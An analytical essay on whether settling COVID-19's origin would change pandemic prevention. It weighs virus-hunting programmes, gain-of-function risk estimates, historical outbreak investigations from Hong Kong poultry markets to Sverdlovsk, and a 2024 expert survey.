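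The largest completed programme was PREDICT, which the US Agency for International Development (USAID) funded from 2009 to 2020. It cost about $200 million and identified 1,173 viruses, of which 958 were new. It also closed some high-risk bat caves, encouraged people who drink palm sap to keep bats away from it, and, according to *Interventions to Reduce Risk for Pathogen Spillover and Early Disease Spread*, trained local staff and strengthened laboratories that could detect both known and new diseases. Makowski reported in *Zoonotic Disease Research Program Shut Down* that the programme was closing at the end of its ten-year funding.

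GAO found that virus field research had helped with responding to outbreaks and, to some extent, with predicting them. In 2016, for instance, federally funded researchers warned that SARS-like bat viruses could cause another outbreak. But GAO could not establish with certainty how much this research helps prevent outbreaks, partly because nobody can observe an outbreak that was prevented.

There are reasons to doubt that searching for new animal viruses does much to prevent pandemics. Only one of the new viruses found by the virus-discovery program PREDICT is known to cause disease in people, and researchers found it while helping to investigate a human outbreak. Vaccines are also often held up by steps other than finding the virus. Scientists discovered the Zika and Rift Valley fever viruses in animals decades ago, yet in 2024 there was still no licensed human vaccine against either.

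Sampling more animals also brings diminishing returns. In data that Bernstein and colleagues present on fruit bats, sampling 325 animals gives 26 viruses, or about one for every 12 animals. Finding another 26 would take about 2,380 more animals, or one for every 92. The rarer viruses found later may be more dangerous, but if the risk of an accident is roughly proportional to the number of animals caught, finding each one carries more than seven times the accident risk of finding an earlier one.

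USAID launched a successor, DEEP VZN, in October 2021, with a planned budget of $125 million. The programme aimed to collect nearly half a million specimens and isolate at least 12,000 new viruses, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US halts virus-hunting research program amid concerns over outbreak risks*. That December, two White House officials who worked on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness privately advised USAID to shut it down. In September 2023, BMJ Group reported that USAID had shut the programme down because of "the relative risks and impact of our programming". The programme had received about 10% of its funding and had not started fieldwork (Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*).

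These officials could oppose the programme without knowing how COVID-19 began. One of them, Jason Matheny, told the BMJ that the agency had probably decided the risks exceeded the benefits. Senator James Risch, who had blocked the funding, made a similar argument in Vote Smart's *Risch on Termination of Virus Hunting Program*, adding that USAID lacked the controls to secure the viruses it found. The possibility of an accident in Wuhan surely made people more receptive to such warnings, but the stated case against the programme was about accidents in general.

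The budget illustration assumes 0.40 spillover pandemics per decade. A worldwide discovery programme that prevented 1% of them would do more harm than good if it caused more than 0.004 pandemics per decade. On Alexander's numbers, that threshold is 2.0% of the total risk from research if COVID-19 was a spillover and 1.4% if it was an accident. The origin would determine whether the programme was harmful only if the programme's share of that risk lay between 1.4% and 2.0%. If the programme prevents almost no pandemics, even a small accident risk makes it harmful, whatever caused COVID-19.

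The origin matters much more for the sceptic in the earlier example. The programme would do more harm than good if it accounted for more than about 44% of all research risk after proof of a spillover, but that threshold would fall to 2.2% after proof of an accident. A sensible person could easily support the programme if a spillover were proven and want to close it if an accident were.

A government can avoid some of this uncertainty by treating the parts of a programme separately. Testing farm workers for antibodies adds little risk. Sequencing inactivated samples adds more, because someone still has to catch the animals, and growing thousands of unknown viruses adds still more. The cheaper and safer parts provide much of the early warning.

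Shutting down a whole programme also ends those parts. The US National Institutes of Health had planned to spend $82 million on ten centres that studied viruses capable of jumping from animals to people. In June 2025 it told one of them that the network's research was "unsafe for Americans and not a good use of taxpayer funding", without explaining what the danger was (SafetyNews). Bernstein and colleagues had used these centres' contracts to estimate the cost of early detection, one of the measures that depend least on the origin. The closure also ended a project that tracked high-risk viruses and strengthened outbreak response in Africa and Southeast Asia, according to GHTC's *Innovation Interrupted*.

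The research in favour of virus discovery calls for some caution. Peter Daszak of EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit group that passed US research money to the Wuhan institute, is an author of the Dobson, Bernstein and Keusch papers. He declared in the Dobson paper that his organisation had received PREDICT funding and that he sat on the board of the Global Virome Project, a proposal to find most of the world's unknown animal viruses. These ties do not make the estimates wrong, but an independent estimate would be useful because Bernstein and colleagues took their price for virus discovery from that project's own proposed budget.

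### Gain-of-function research

The argument about gain-of-function research is similar, but the possible harm is greater because the research may produce a virus that spreads more easily than anything in nature. More than 150 virologists defend the research in *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues, 2023). They point out that gain-of-function methods have many harmless uses, including in cancer treatments, and that the vast majority of virology experiments could not make a pandemic more likely. For the few that could, they argue that the benefits "often far outweigh the theoretical risks". Their examples include experiments showing that H5N1 avian influenza could become transmissible between mammals, and others that showed, years before COVID-19, that bat coronaviruses were a danger to people.

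These warnings were useful, but they could help prevent a pandemic only if governments acted on them. Governments knew about the danger from bat coronaviruses and were still unprepared. CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research* reports that a later GAO review of work from 2019 to 2024 found experts divided over whether the riskiest experiments had contributed directly to vaccines or treatments. Some said the work had informed drug development, while others thought it could do little or nothing to help with vaccines or predict outbreaks. Experts agreed much more widely that the experiments are inherently risky.

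Published estimates of that risk differ enormously. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk from experiments with dangerous, transmissible influenza viruses. Accident records suggested a 0.2% chance per laboratory per year that somebody becomes infected, and models of how influenza spreads gave a 5–60% chance that such an infection would spread widely. Multiplying these gives roughly a 0.01–0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory does the work. Allowing for how deadly the virus might be, Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

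Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist whose laboratory had done some of the disputed experiments, replied that such an accident would happen less than once every 33 billion years. He argued that average accident rates did not apply to his laboratory, which had extra equipment, specially trained staff and other protections.

Much of the disagreement is about whether safety measures fail independently. If each of several barriers fails once in a thousand times, and the failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail together is tiny. But a tired worker or a badly maintained building can defeat more than one barrier at once. It is also hard to be confident enough in any such model to accept so low an estimate. Giving even a 1% probability to Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure implies a risk of at least one in a million per year, over 30,000 times Fouchier's estimate.

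The benefits are even harder to quantify. Goodrum and colleagues list what researchers learned from the experiments but do not estimate how many lives they saved. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, a laboratory would have to save 2,000 lives for every year of such work to justify the risk. I doubt that many of the most dangerous experiments meet that threshold.

That argument predates COVID-19 and does not depend on COVID-19 having been an accident. In the earlier historical table, the estimated rate of research-caused pandemics was at most three times as high with proof of an accident as with proof of a spillover. By comparison, Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of expected deaths ranges from 2,000 to 1.4 million, a factor of 700. For most people, then, the origin will matter less than their views on laboratory safety, how widely an escaped virus would spread, and whether the research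 helps.

Learning that the pandemic came from research could still change the minds of people who think Fouchier's figure is roughly right for laboratories in general, since such a pandemic would be almost impossible to reconcile with it. Fouchier could reply that the Wuhan institute did much of its work at a lower biosafety level than his. The lesson would also depend on the kind of accident. If a natural virus escaped from storage or infected a field researcher, the main lesson would be about collecting and handling viruses. Only the escape of an altered virus would be direct evidence against altering viruses, and SAGO found no scientific evidence favouring that account.

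Proof that COVID-19 spilled over from animals would not show that it is safe to do experiments that could make a pandemic virus more transmissible. It would rule out one possible laboratory accident, but the others would remain on record. A ban on these few experiments can therefore be justified without knowing the origin. The origin matters more for borderline research, where a reviewer expects some benefit and a moderately higher estimate of accident risk could change the decision.

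The table compares the measures, assuming that investigators learn only whether COVID-19 began with a spillover or a research-related accident.

| Measure | What stays the same | What changes in size or place | Could it become harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and sewage surveillance | The methods and most sites | Extra sites near wildlife farms or laboratories | No |
| Outbreak containment | Isolation, tracing and quarantine | Urgency of compulsory accident reporting | No |
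| Vaccines developed in advance | Work on coronaviruses and influenza | Which other virus families come next | No |
| Clean indoor air | Everything | Nothing | No |
| Testing at farms and markets | Some testing of high-risk animals and workers | The number of tests and the balance between wildlife and livestock | No |
| Testing laboratory and field staff | Stored blood samples and tests after illness | How often to test, and who holds the samples | No |
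| Limits on the wildlife trade | Hygiene rules and removing the riskiest species | Whether a costly ban is worthwhile | No |
| Forest protection | Cheap protection, which the carbon savings justify | Expensive protection, slightly | No |
| Laboratory and field safety | Training, reporting and basic standards | Strictness of the rules and inspections | No |
| Collecting unknown animal viruses | Antibody tests on people who work with animals | The number of expeditions and live samples | Yes, especially in the eyes of people who had trusted laboratories |
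| Gain-of-function research | Harmless uses, and limits on the most dangerous experiments | How strictly to review borderline work | Yes, for some borderline experiments |

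## Did settling the origin of earlier outbreaks change prevention?

Investigators have traced many earlier outbreaks to a source, so it is possible to check whether those findings led anyone to change a rule. Gallo and Jamison looked at a few cases and concluded that knowing the origin had made little difference "in most if not all cases". They expect the same of COVID-19.

### Gallo and Jamison's examples

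HIV is the best example Gallo and Jamison give in TIME. About 14 years passed between the identification of the virus and proof that it had come from a particular group of chimpanzees. People went on living in and visiting the rainforests where it had crossed into humans, and public policy, they write, "changed little". They add that scientists learned where SARS came from, but SARS-CoV-2 still emerged. The 1918 influenza may have begun in army barracks, yet armies still housed soldiers in barracks during the Second World War. By their count, it also took about a decade to establish the origin of the SARS virus and seven years to trace the 2009 influenza pandemic to pigs in Mexico.

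The history of HIV supports their claim if "origin" means the animal the virus came from. But policy did change when doctors learned how people were catching the virus. American blood banks began testing donations in 1985, long before anyone had identified chimpanzees as the source, and Gallo's own laboratory helped develop the test.

The other examples are weaker. Nobody has established that the 1918 pandemic began in barracks. Learning about SARS did not prevent the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic, but governments may have failed to act on what they learned. Gallo and Jamison's conclusion is also mainly about how people "treated and dealt with the disease" once it was spreading, while the origin is more likely to matter for preventing the first infection.

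### Poultry markets and pig farms

In 1997 an H5N1 avian influenza virus infected 18 people in Hong Kong and killed six. The first patient fell ill in May, and by late December officials had connected the virus to live poultry. They ordered the slaughter of all poultry in the city's markets and farms and stopped the live trade for seven weeks. *Risk for Infection with Highly Pathogenic Influenza A Virus (H5N1) in Chickens* (Kung, Morris and colleagues, 2007) reports that no more people fell ill after that, and that nobody has since detected that genetic variant.

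Other H5N1 variants reached Hong Kong's poultry in 2001 and again in 2002, when the virus infected 22 of the city's 146 chicken farms. Kung and colleagues compared 16 of these with 46 uninfected farms. Seven of the 16 infected farms had sold chickens directly to retail markets, versus three of the 46 uninfected ones. The markets mixed birds from many places and kept them for days, so people and equipment returning from a market could bring the virus to a farm. Stricter rules that applied only to farms would not have addressed the spread of the virus in markets.

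Hong Kong tightened the rules for its live poultry markets in stages. From July 2001, traders had to empty and disinfect their stalls once a month and leave them without birds for a day. In 2002 the government banned the sale of live quail, which often carried a virus that shared genes with the 1997 strain. In 2008 it banned keeping live poultry in the markets overnight.

Leung, Lau and colleagues measured the effects using almost 12 years of samples from under the cages (*Avian Influenza and Ban on Overnight Poultry Storage in Live Poultry Markets*, 2012). H5N1 was too rare to count, so they tracked H9N2, a milder bird influenza. The overnight ban reduced the rate at which they found H9N2 in chickens by 84% (plausible range about 40% to 96%). Adding a second monthly rest day earlier had made no clear difference. Few prevention policies have evidence this good, although H9N2 is only a stand-in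 for H5N1 and other things changed over those years.

The lesson also applied to H7N9 influenza. When it began infecting people in mainland China in 2013, officials intervened in live poultry markets there too. *Effectiveness of Live Poultry Market Interventions on Human Infection with Avian Influenza* estimates that four kinds of intervention reduced daily infections by an average of 34% to 98% in the fifth wave, and that permanent closure worked best. This is a clear exception to Gallo and Jamison's claim.

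Malaysia's first Nipah virus outbreak shows that a mistaken explanation can do harm. In September 1998, pig farmers in the state of Perak began to fall ill with inflammation of the brain. Officials suspected Japanese encephalitis, which mosquitoes spread, so they vaccinated people against it and tried to control the mosquitoes. According to *Nipah Virus*, cases kept rising until March 1999, when scientists confirmed a new virus and recognised that people were catching it from pigs. The patients' ages and jobs had been a clue, because about three quarters of Japanese encephalitis cases occur in children under 15, but most of these patients were men who worked with pigs.

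Once officials knew that pigs were spreading the virus, they could take effective action. Malaysia culled 1.1 million pigs, 45% of the national herd, and the outbreak ended after 265 cases and 105 deaths. Singapore, where 11 abattoir workers had fallen ill, ended its own outbreak by stopping imports of Malaysian pigs, according to *Vaccine Development for Nipah Virus Infection in Pigs*. Both the wrong explanation and the right one involved a natural virus, so knowing that the disease was natural was not enough to decide whether to act against mosquitoes or pigs.

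It is harder to show that the discovery changed pig farming. Fruit bats carry Nipah virus, and *Agricultural intensification, priming for persistence and the emergence of Nipah virus* suggests that pigs caught it from half-eaten fruit or from bat droppings and urine. That is a reason to keep fruit trees away from pigsties. But Malaysia's main reform dates from 1991 and was a response to pollution and land disputes. It called for moving farms into designated areas with better waste treatment and biosecurity. *Mental Model of Malaysian Pig Farmers* reports that by 2007 only three of the 13 states had approved such areas.

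*An emerging zoonotic disease to be concerned about* lists Nipah outbreaks up to November 2023, with none in Malaysia after 1999. This is only weak evidence that the risk fell, because Malaysia had no recognised outbreaks before 1998 either. Bangladesh has had 335 confirmed cases. People there often catch the virus by drinking raw palm sap that bats have contaminated, and culling pigs would not prevent those infections.

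### The civet trade after SARS

SARS supports Gallo and Jamison's argument better, though the useful discovery came much sooner than they imply. By May 2003, about six months after the first known cases, scientists had found a closely related virus in civets, small cat-like mammals that traders sold for food in Guangdong. The province ordered an end to the wildlife trade and told farms to quarantine their animals. Around the start of June, Taipei Times reported that ducks and rabbits had replaced the civets in the cages of a large market in Guangzhou.

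That summer the national government lifted a four-month ban on trading civets and 53 other species, after its forestry officials said they could find no evidence to confirm the animals' link to SARS. In December 2003 and January 2004, four more people in Guangzhou caught SARS, some of them through a restaurant that served civets. Officials then seized and killed thousands of the animals. Later in 2004, after a survey found the virus in 70% of 103 civets from Guangdong, China moved to take civets off menus, according to CIDRAP's *To fight SARS, China moves to knock civets off menus*.

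Nobody is known to have caught this virus from an animal since then. The cull and the later restrictions may have helped, but people kept eating civets. The South China Morning Post cited a police estimate that diners in southern China ate tens of thousands a year. Dialogue Earth describes a 2007 operation in which Guangdong officials confiscated 15 civets and 22 kilograms of civet cutlets, a tiny share of a trade that size. Wildlife was still being sold years later in Wuhan, where *Animal sales from Wuhan wet markets immediately prior to the COVID-19 pandemic* counts 47,381 wild animals of 38 species sold between May 2017 and November 2019.

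China banned eating wildlife in 2020 as a precaution, when nobody had found an animal source for COVID-19. In 2003, it had strong evidence linking a particular animal to SARS, but it relaxed an earlier wildlife ban within months. So governments can adopt strict rules without identifying the source of an outbreak, and identifying it doesn't ensure that the rules will last.

More detail about SARS could have supported a cheaper alternative to mass slaughter on civet farms. *Antibodies to SARS Coronavirus in Civets* found signs of past infection far more often in civets from a Guangzhou market than in civets from farms, so the animals may have caught the virus mainly during transport and sale. If so, testing and quarantine along the trade route might be enough to protect people. But *Review of Bats and SARS* notes that at least one patient in the second outbreak had no contact with civets, so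 a rule that covered only civets might have missed other species.

### Smallpox in Birmingham

In August 1978, ten months after the last natural case of smallpox, a medical photographer named Janet Parker caught the disease at the University of Birmingham in England. She worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory. She died in September, her mother had a mild case, and health officials quarantined more than 300 people.

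A government inquiry under the microbiologist R. A. Shooter finished in under four months. Its report, Shooter (1980), *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence*, expressed "no doubt" that the virus had come from the laboratory. The inquiry could not be certain how the virus had reached Parker, but thought the most likely route was a service duct leading to a small room upstairs, where she telephoned suppliers several times a day. When investigators released harmless tracer particles in the laboratory, some reached that room. Alternatively, a colleague who visited both the laboratory and her studio might have carried the virus on hands or clothes.

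The inquiry found many other faults that needed correcting whichever route the virus had taken. Laboratory staff lacked adequate training and did not follow their own department's safety rules. The university had not inspected the department since 1975, and the safety committee responsible for it had not met for 18 months. Government advisers had approved the laboratory in 1976, although it lacked an airlock and a shower, partly because they trusted the virologist in charge.

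In January 1979 the government accepted the substance of the report. According to Hansard (1979), the record of debates in Parliament, ministers would require laboratories to report work with the most dangerous pathogens and would review each laboratory annually. They also planned to replace voluntary approval with compulsory licences. New inspections had already found other laboratories that needed to improve their procedures.

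In 1966 smallpox infected 73 people in the same region, but nobody held a formal inquiry into the origin. Smallpox was still common abroad, so people assumed that a traveller had brought it in. The first person infected was probably another photographer who had worked in Parker's studio. Shooter's group thought that the laboratory had probably been the source and that an inquiry might have revealed this. An inquiry might not have changed much, though. The laboratory invited two outside experts to examine its precautions, and both were satisfied, even though staff were handling the virus on open benches.

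Finding the source of an outbreak did not guarantee safety either. In 1973 smallpox escaped from a laboratory in London and killed two people. An inquiry into the escape led to a new code of practice, a national advisory group and inspections of laboratories, including the one in Birmingham. But nobody made sure that people followed the improved rules.

The risk fell after 1978, mainly because most laboratories gave up the smallpox virus. *Post-Eradication Operations* reports that 75 laboratories held it in 1975, seven at the end of 1979, and two from 1984. The World Health Organization had started working to reduce the number in 1976, but the Birmingham outbreak and the eradication of the disease gave laboratories "a strong incentive" to cooperate.

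Britain had two laboratory escapes of smallpox and one probable escape in the 13 years from 1966 to 1978, and has had none since. At the earlier rate, the chance of no escapes would have been about 10% over the next decade and about 1 in 10,000 over 40 years. The inquiry into the 1978 outbreak explains only part of this change, because it is much easier for laboratories to give up a virus that no longer exists in nature.

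### SARS in the laboratory and a leaking drain

In September 2003 a student in Singapore caught SARS after working on West Nile virus in a laboratory that was also growing the SARS virus. A review panel reported that month that the SARS virus had contaminated his West Nile samples, according to *The Review Panel On New SARS Case And Biosafety* (2003), a statement from Singapore's Ministry of Health. The student's virus closely matched the laboratory's strain. The panel also found that practices varied widely among Singapore's three biosafety level-3 laboratories, and it recommended certification, regular audits, better training and a national law. The laboratory where the student had worked stopped all its level-3 work until it could meet the recommendations.

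Parliament debated the law two years later. In its *Public Consultation On The Proposed Biological Agents And Toxins Act*, the ministry cited both the SARS infections in Singapore, Taiwan and China and the growing number of institutions handling dangerous pathogens. The minister who introduced the bill began with the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States (Sadasivan's *The Biological Agents And Toxins Act Second Reading Speech*, 2005). A national committee was already studying gaps in biosafety. The accident probably sped up the law, but Singapore might well have passed one without it.

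Singapore's findings did not prevent the laboratory infections in Taiwan that December or in Beijing over the next few months. Investigators in Beijing concluded that staff had probably used virus that they believed was inactivated but had not adequately tested, though the investigators could not completely rule out other explanations (Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons*). The World Health Organization then asked all its member states to review their safety standards. No further laboratory infections with the 2003 virus seem to have occurred, although fewer people may have been working with it after the epidemic.

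The Singapore and Beijing labs made different mistakes, and each might not have happened in the other city. Better protective equipment for people who knowingly handle live SARS virus would not have helped in either case, because the Singapore student thought he had West Nile virus and the Beijing staff thought their SARS virus was dead. To catch either mistake, an inspector would have had to check the samples.

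The 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in southern England had a simpler cause. On 3 August vets confirmed the disease, which affects cattle, pigs and sheep, at a farm a few kilometres from Pirbright, where a research institute and a vaccine company shared a site. The strain matched one that both were using. By early September, government investigators had concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old drains on its way to a treatment plant, and that lorries from a building project had carried contaminated mud past the farm. The people responsible for the site knew the drains needed work but had not agreed who should pay for it.

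That finding led to repairs that nobody would have made knowing only that the virus came from a laboratory. It also exposed a conflict of interest, since the ministry that licensed the institute also paid for much of its work. An independent review recommended that Britain bring human and animal pathogens under one regulator, and the workplace safety agency took over the inspections. In November 2007 live virus from the vaccine plant entered the drains again, but this time none of it escaped into the environment. This suggests that the repairs helped, though one incident can't prove that the whole system was safer.

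### Thirteen years of denial at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. US officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory there, but the Soviet government denied it, and the security service confiscated hospital records. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible.

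That year a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson began interviewing survivors and relatives. The team mapped where the victims had been during the day and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. Tissue samples that local pathologists had hidden showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. The team published its map in 1994, 15 years after the release. It had established the source without access to the laboratory, but it could not show what had gone wrong inside. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, later gave a second-hand account that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it.

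Concealment mostly delayed the political consequences. In 1986 members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange more information, partly because of suspicions about Sverdlovsk. Yeltsin banned offensive biological work in 1992, and Russia agreed to visits by American and British experts, but the visits ended within a few years. The treaty still has no inspection system. Russia's military laboratories have remained closed, so outsiders can't tell whether the risk of another release fell.

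After the 1979 anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk, the Soviet managers may have learned to check their filters. Other countries could not learn this from the accident for 13 years, because the official explanation during that time was contaminated meat.

### Why the details matter

In most of these outbreaks, investigators found a remedy by discovering which barrier between the pathogen and people had failed, a more specific finding than whether the source was an animal or a laboratory.

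| Outbreak | Broad origin | What went wrong, or probably did | Time from first known cases to that finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1, Hong Kong, 1997 | Spillover | Live poultry carried the virus into crowded markets | About 7 months |
| Nipah, Malaysia, 1998 | Spillover | Pigs passed a bat virus to farmers | About 6 months |
| SARS, Guangdong, 2002 | Spillover | Traders sold infected civets | About 6 months |
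| Smallpox, Birmingham, 1978 | Accident | Staff broke safety rules, and a duct may have carried the virus upstairs | About 4 months |
| SARS, Singapore, 2003 | Accident | SARS virus contaminated other samples | Less than 1 month |
| SARS, Beijing, 2004 | Accident | Staff used virus without adequate tests that it was inactive | About 3 months |
| Foot-and-mouth disease, Pirbright, 2007 | Accident | Old drains leaked | About 5 weeks |
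| Anthrax, Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Accident | Workers may have left out a filter | At least 13 years |

Gallo and Jamison are right that full explanations take a long time, but the finding useful for prevention usually came within months. Hong Kong needed several more years to learn which market rules worked best, but it could start with the simple ones in the meantime.

Vineis and Salmaso (2021) argue in *The Origin of Sars-CoV-2* that scientists need to reconstruct the causal chain to predict further spillovers or accidents. Knowing the chain is more useful than knowing only the category of origin, because the chain has several links and the easiest one to break may not be the first. For example, Hong Kong could not stop wild birds from carrying influenza, but it could break a later link by emptying its market stalls at night.

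The writer Jamie Metzl relies on the same reasoning in his plane-crash comparison in The Hill's *Why fully investigating COVID-19's origins still matters*. The De Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, is a good example. One broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954. Nobody knew why, so engineers made dozens of changes to guard against the most likely causes, especially fire. Flights resumed in March, and in April another Comet broke up. After the second crash, tests on a complete fuselage in a water tank showed that repeated pressurisation was cracking the metal cabin. Later Comets had a stronger fuselage and differently shaped windows.

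The engineers had acted against every cause they thought plausible, as some people say governments should do to prevent pandemics. Their changes were sensible, and some may have prevented fires, but none addressed the fault that was destroying the planes. This approach doesn't protect against causes that nobody has thought of.

Air accident investigators have some advantages that outbreak investigators lack, however. Planes of the same model share parts, so one discovery can protect a whole fleet, while laboratories and markets vary much more. Planes also carry flight recorders, and international rules require an investigation after a serious accident. Under those rules, the investigation's purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

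In Birmingham, the attempt to assign blame delayed the official publication of Shooter's report. Britain's safety agency prosecuted the university, and the government's lawyers advised against publishing the report until the case was over. The magistrates dismissed the charges, and the report officially appeared in July 1980, 19 months after it was completed. The delay probably did little harm, because laboratory directors had received copies in the meantime and a trade union leader had given the report to the press. A similar delay could do much more harm if only the people involved in the court case knew what to fix.

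### Limits of these cases

These cases do not show how often an investigation leads to reform, because they are not a random sample. Outbreaks that changed the rules are easier to remember and better documented than those that did not. Scientists linked MERS to camels within about two years, but people still keep camels and some still catch the virus. Tracing the 2009 influenza pandemic to Mexican pigs did not transform pig farming either. Both outbreaks fit Gallo and Jamison's view.

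MERS also shows that a precise finding is of limited use when the remedy is unpopular. Many people would lose income or a favourite food if they gave up camels or civets, whereas repairing a drain inconveniences hardly anyone. Hong Kong compromised by changing how markets kept live chickens while still letting people buy them.

Many of the reforms might have happened anyway. Malaysia's pig farming areas, Singapore's work on biosafety and the effort to reduce stocks of smallpox virus all began before the relevant accident or outbreak, so the finding could at most have hastened or strengthened them. Hong Kong's overnight ban is better evidence because researchers measured conditions before and after it, but they could not compare the city with an identical one that had kept the old rules.

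Most of the outbreaks were also small, which made them easier to trace. Parker had one workplace and a few dozen close contacts. Anthrax hardly ever spreads between people, so investigators in Sverdlovsk could still use a map of victims to find the source 13 years later. By the time doctors in Wuhan recognised COVID-19, it had been spreading between people for weeks, so a map of early patients may show where it was spreading more clearly than where it began. SARS is the only outbreak here that reached many countries, and investigators had a second chance to study it when the virus crossed from animals to people again.

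### What investigators could still learn about COVID-19

To be useful for prevention, findings about the origin of COVID-19 would need to be specific, such as which farm supplied an infected animal or which laboratory procedure failed. Studying viral genomes might increase scientists' confidence in one broad origin, but it would probably not reveal such details. Experts broadly agree that the 1977 influenza virus had been in a laboratory, but they still don't know which procedure to correct.

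Much of the evidence that could provide this detail is missing. Metzl writes that Chinese authorities destroyed biological samples and hid laboratory records, and China has still not shared much of the information that WHO requested. Officials closed the Huanan market on 1 January 2020, and nobody has reported testing the live wild mammals sold there. The animals that could have confirmed a source are almost certainly dead. Osterholm notes in his CIDRAP commentary that the chance of finding definitive evidence declines with time.

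Sverdlovsk offers some reason to keep looking for the origin of COVID-19, because doctors there had kept samples without the authorities' knowledge, and a change of government allowed people to talk. But that investigation identified only the site of the release. A similar success in Wuhan might end the dispute about the broad origin without showing what needs to be repaired.

The Birmingham inquiry is a more useful precedent for an incomplete investigation. Shooter's group never proved how the virus reached Parker, but its close examination of the laboratory found untrained staff, ignored rules and missed inspections. A similar examination of Wuhan's laboratories and the farms that supplied its markets could find faults worth correcting at both, even if it did not show which had started the pandemic. This would require access that China has not given, but other governments could examine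 their own laboratories and farms. Such inspections are worth doing however COVID-19 began, although they might miss the failure that caused it.

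## What do experts say they would change if the origin were known?

Gallo and Jamison doubted that knowing the origin would change how the world prepares for another pandemic. Ackerman and colleagues asked 168 other scientists to imagine that investigators had found out how COVID-19 began. Of these, 74% said their views on preventing the first infection would change if it was a research-related accident, and 46% said they would change if it was a spillover.

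The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilization, published the survey in February 2024. The team invited 1,138 experts to answer anonymously and got usable answers from 168 of them (15%), in 47 countries. Of these, 78 worked in epidemiology, 74 worked in virology, and the other 16 were biosafety or biosecurity specialists and evolutionary geneticists. The team left out countries that the organisation Freedom House rates "not free", including China and Russia, because the authorities there might put pressure on scientists.

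### What they expect

On average, the respondents gave spillover a probability of 77% and a research-related accident 21%. The median for spillover was 90%, and a quarter of the respondents gave spillover at least 96%. But about one in five thought there was at least a 50% chance of an origin other than spillover. Virologists averaged 82% for spillover and epidemiologists 72%, a difference that could be due to chance.

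Nine in ten thought the next pandemic would most likely come from a spillover, and only 14 people chose an accident. Ackerman and colleagues then asked how proof of each origin would affect these expectations:

| If COVID-19 was… | the next pandemic being… | More likely | No change | Less likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an accident | an accident | 42% | 47% | 11% |
| an accident | a spillover | 22% | 63% | 15% |
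| a spillover | an accident | 10% | 58% | 32% |
| a spillover | a spillover | 36% | 59% | 6% |

If a laboratory accident were proven to have caused COVID-19, 42% of the experts would consider another accident more likely, but only 15% would consider a spillover from animals less likely. So at least 27% would raise their estimate for accidents without lowering their estimate for spillovers. If they were thinking of each cause's share of a fixed total, they would have to lower their estimate for some third cause instead. They were probably thinking of how often each event happens.

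The 11% who would consider another accident less likely may expect laboratories to become more careful after causing a pandemic.

The experts did not have to say how much their estimates would change. Alexander's hypothetical person, whose estimate rises from 21.5% to 27.7%, would give the same answer as the sceptic whose estimate rises from about 1% to 18%, though the sceptic should redirect far more money.

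### What they would want governments to do

The policy questions covered "governance", which includes government policy and other ways of managing a problem, such as professional rules. They dealt separately with first infection, spread and harm. The table gives the share of respondents whose views would change, the targets they mentioned most often, and the number of mentions for each target.

| Stage | If COVID-19 was a spillover | If COVID-19 was an accident |
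|---|---|---|
| First infection | 46%: wet markets (10), contact with wildlife (10), wild meat and the illegal animal trade (7) | 74%: laboratory safety procedures (34), research with dangerous pathogens (16) |
| Spread | 45%: infected people (10), the international community (10), the general public (8), pathogens that could cause a pandemic (8) | 66%: laboratory safety procedures (20), research with dangerous pathogens (13), transparency (10) |
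| Harm | 43%: ways of containing an epidemic (11) | 54%: ways of containing an epidemic (8), the international community (8), laboratory safety procedures (8) |

The kind of action respondents wanted also depended on which origin they assumed. To prevent first infections, they mentioned oversight and regulation 63 times when they assumed an accident and 20 times when they assumed a spillover. To stop the spread, they most often mentioned monitoring and surveillance after a spillover (22 mentions) and oversight and regulation after an accident (40).

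These answers are hard to reconcile with the strong claim that every measure is worth taking to the same extent under either origin. At most 26% of respondents could have said that neither finding would change their views on preventing the first infection, compared with at most 46% for limiting harm. The gap between the two findings shrinks from 28 percentage points for the first infection to 21 for spread and 11 for harm. That is roughly what one would expect if the origin matters less for vaccines and hospital care than for market rules and laboratory inspections.

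The experts' answers are much more consistent with the middle claim, that the same measures are worth having but in different amounts. Of the 168 experts, 116 made at least one specific suggestion. Averaged over the six questions, 94% of them wanted more aggressive measures. They would regulate markets more strictly after proof of a spillover and laboratories more strictly after proof of an accident. But they did not have to keep to a budget, so their answers do not show what they would cut to pay for these measures.

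### Why the percentages probably overstate the effect

It makes sense that proof of an accident would change more minds than proof of a spillover, since most respondents already expected a spillover. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that COVID-19 began with an accident and a 10% chance that the next pandemic will. If proof of an accident would raise their estimate for the next pandemic to 19%, proof of a spillover should lower it only to 9%, which many people would call no change.

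Proof of a spillover would change the views of 46% of respondents on preventing the first infection. This is odd, because four in five already thought a spillover more likely than not. Even if everyone else changed their views, at least a quarter of the sample would be changing theirs after proof of what they already thought likely. I suspect that some of them answered the simpler question of what governments should do about spillovers. Someone who had wanted stricter market rules for years could easily have said so here. The same thing may have happened with the accident question, so 74% is probably too high an estimate of how many people the news would influence.

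The answers about later stages raise a similar doubt. Respondents mentioned laboratory safety procedures eight times as a way to limit harm once a pandemic is under way, when such procedures can do little for people already falling ill. Ackerman and colleagues reasonably interpret the answers about spread as concern with keeping an infection inside the research facility. But some respondents may have repeated their first answer, which would inflate the 66% and the 54%.

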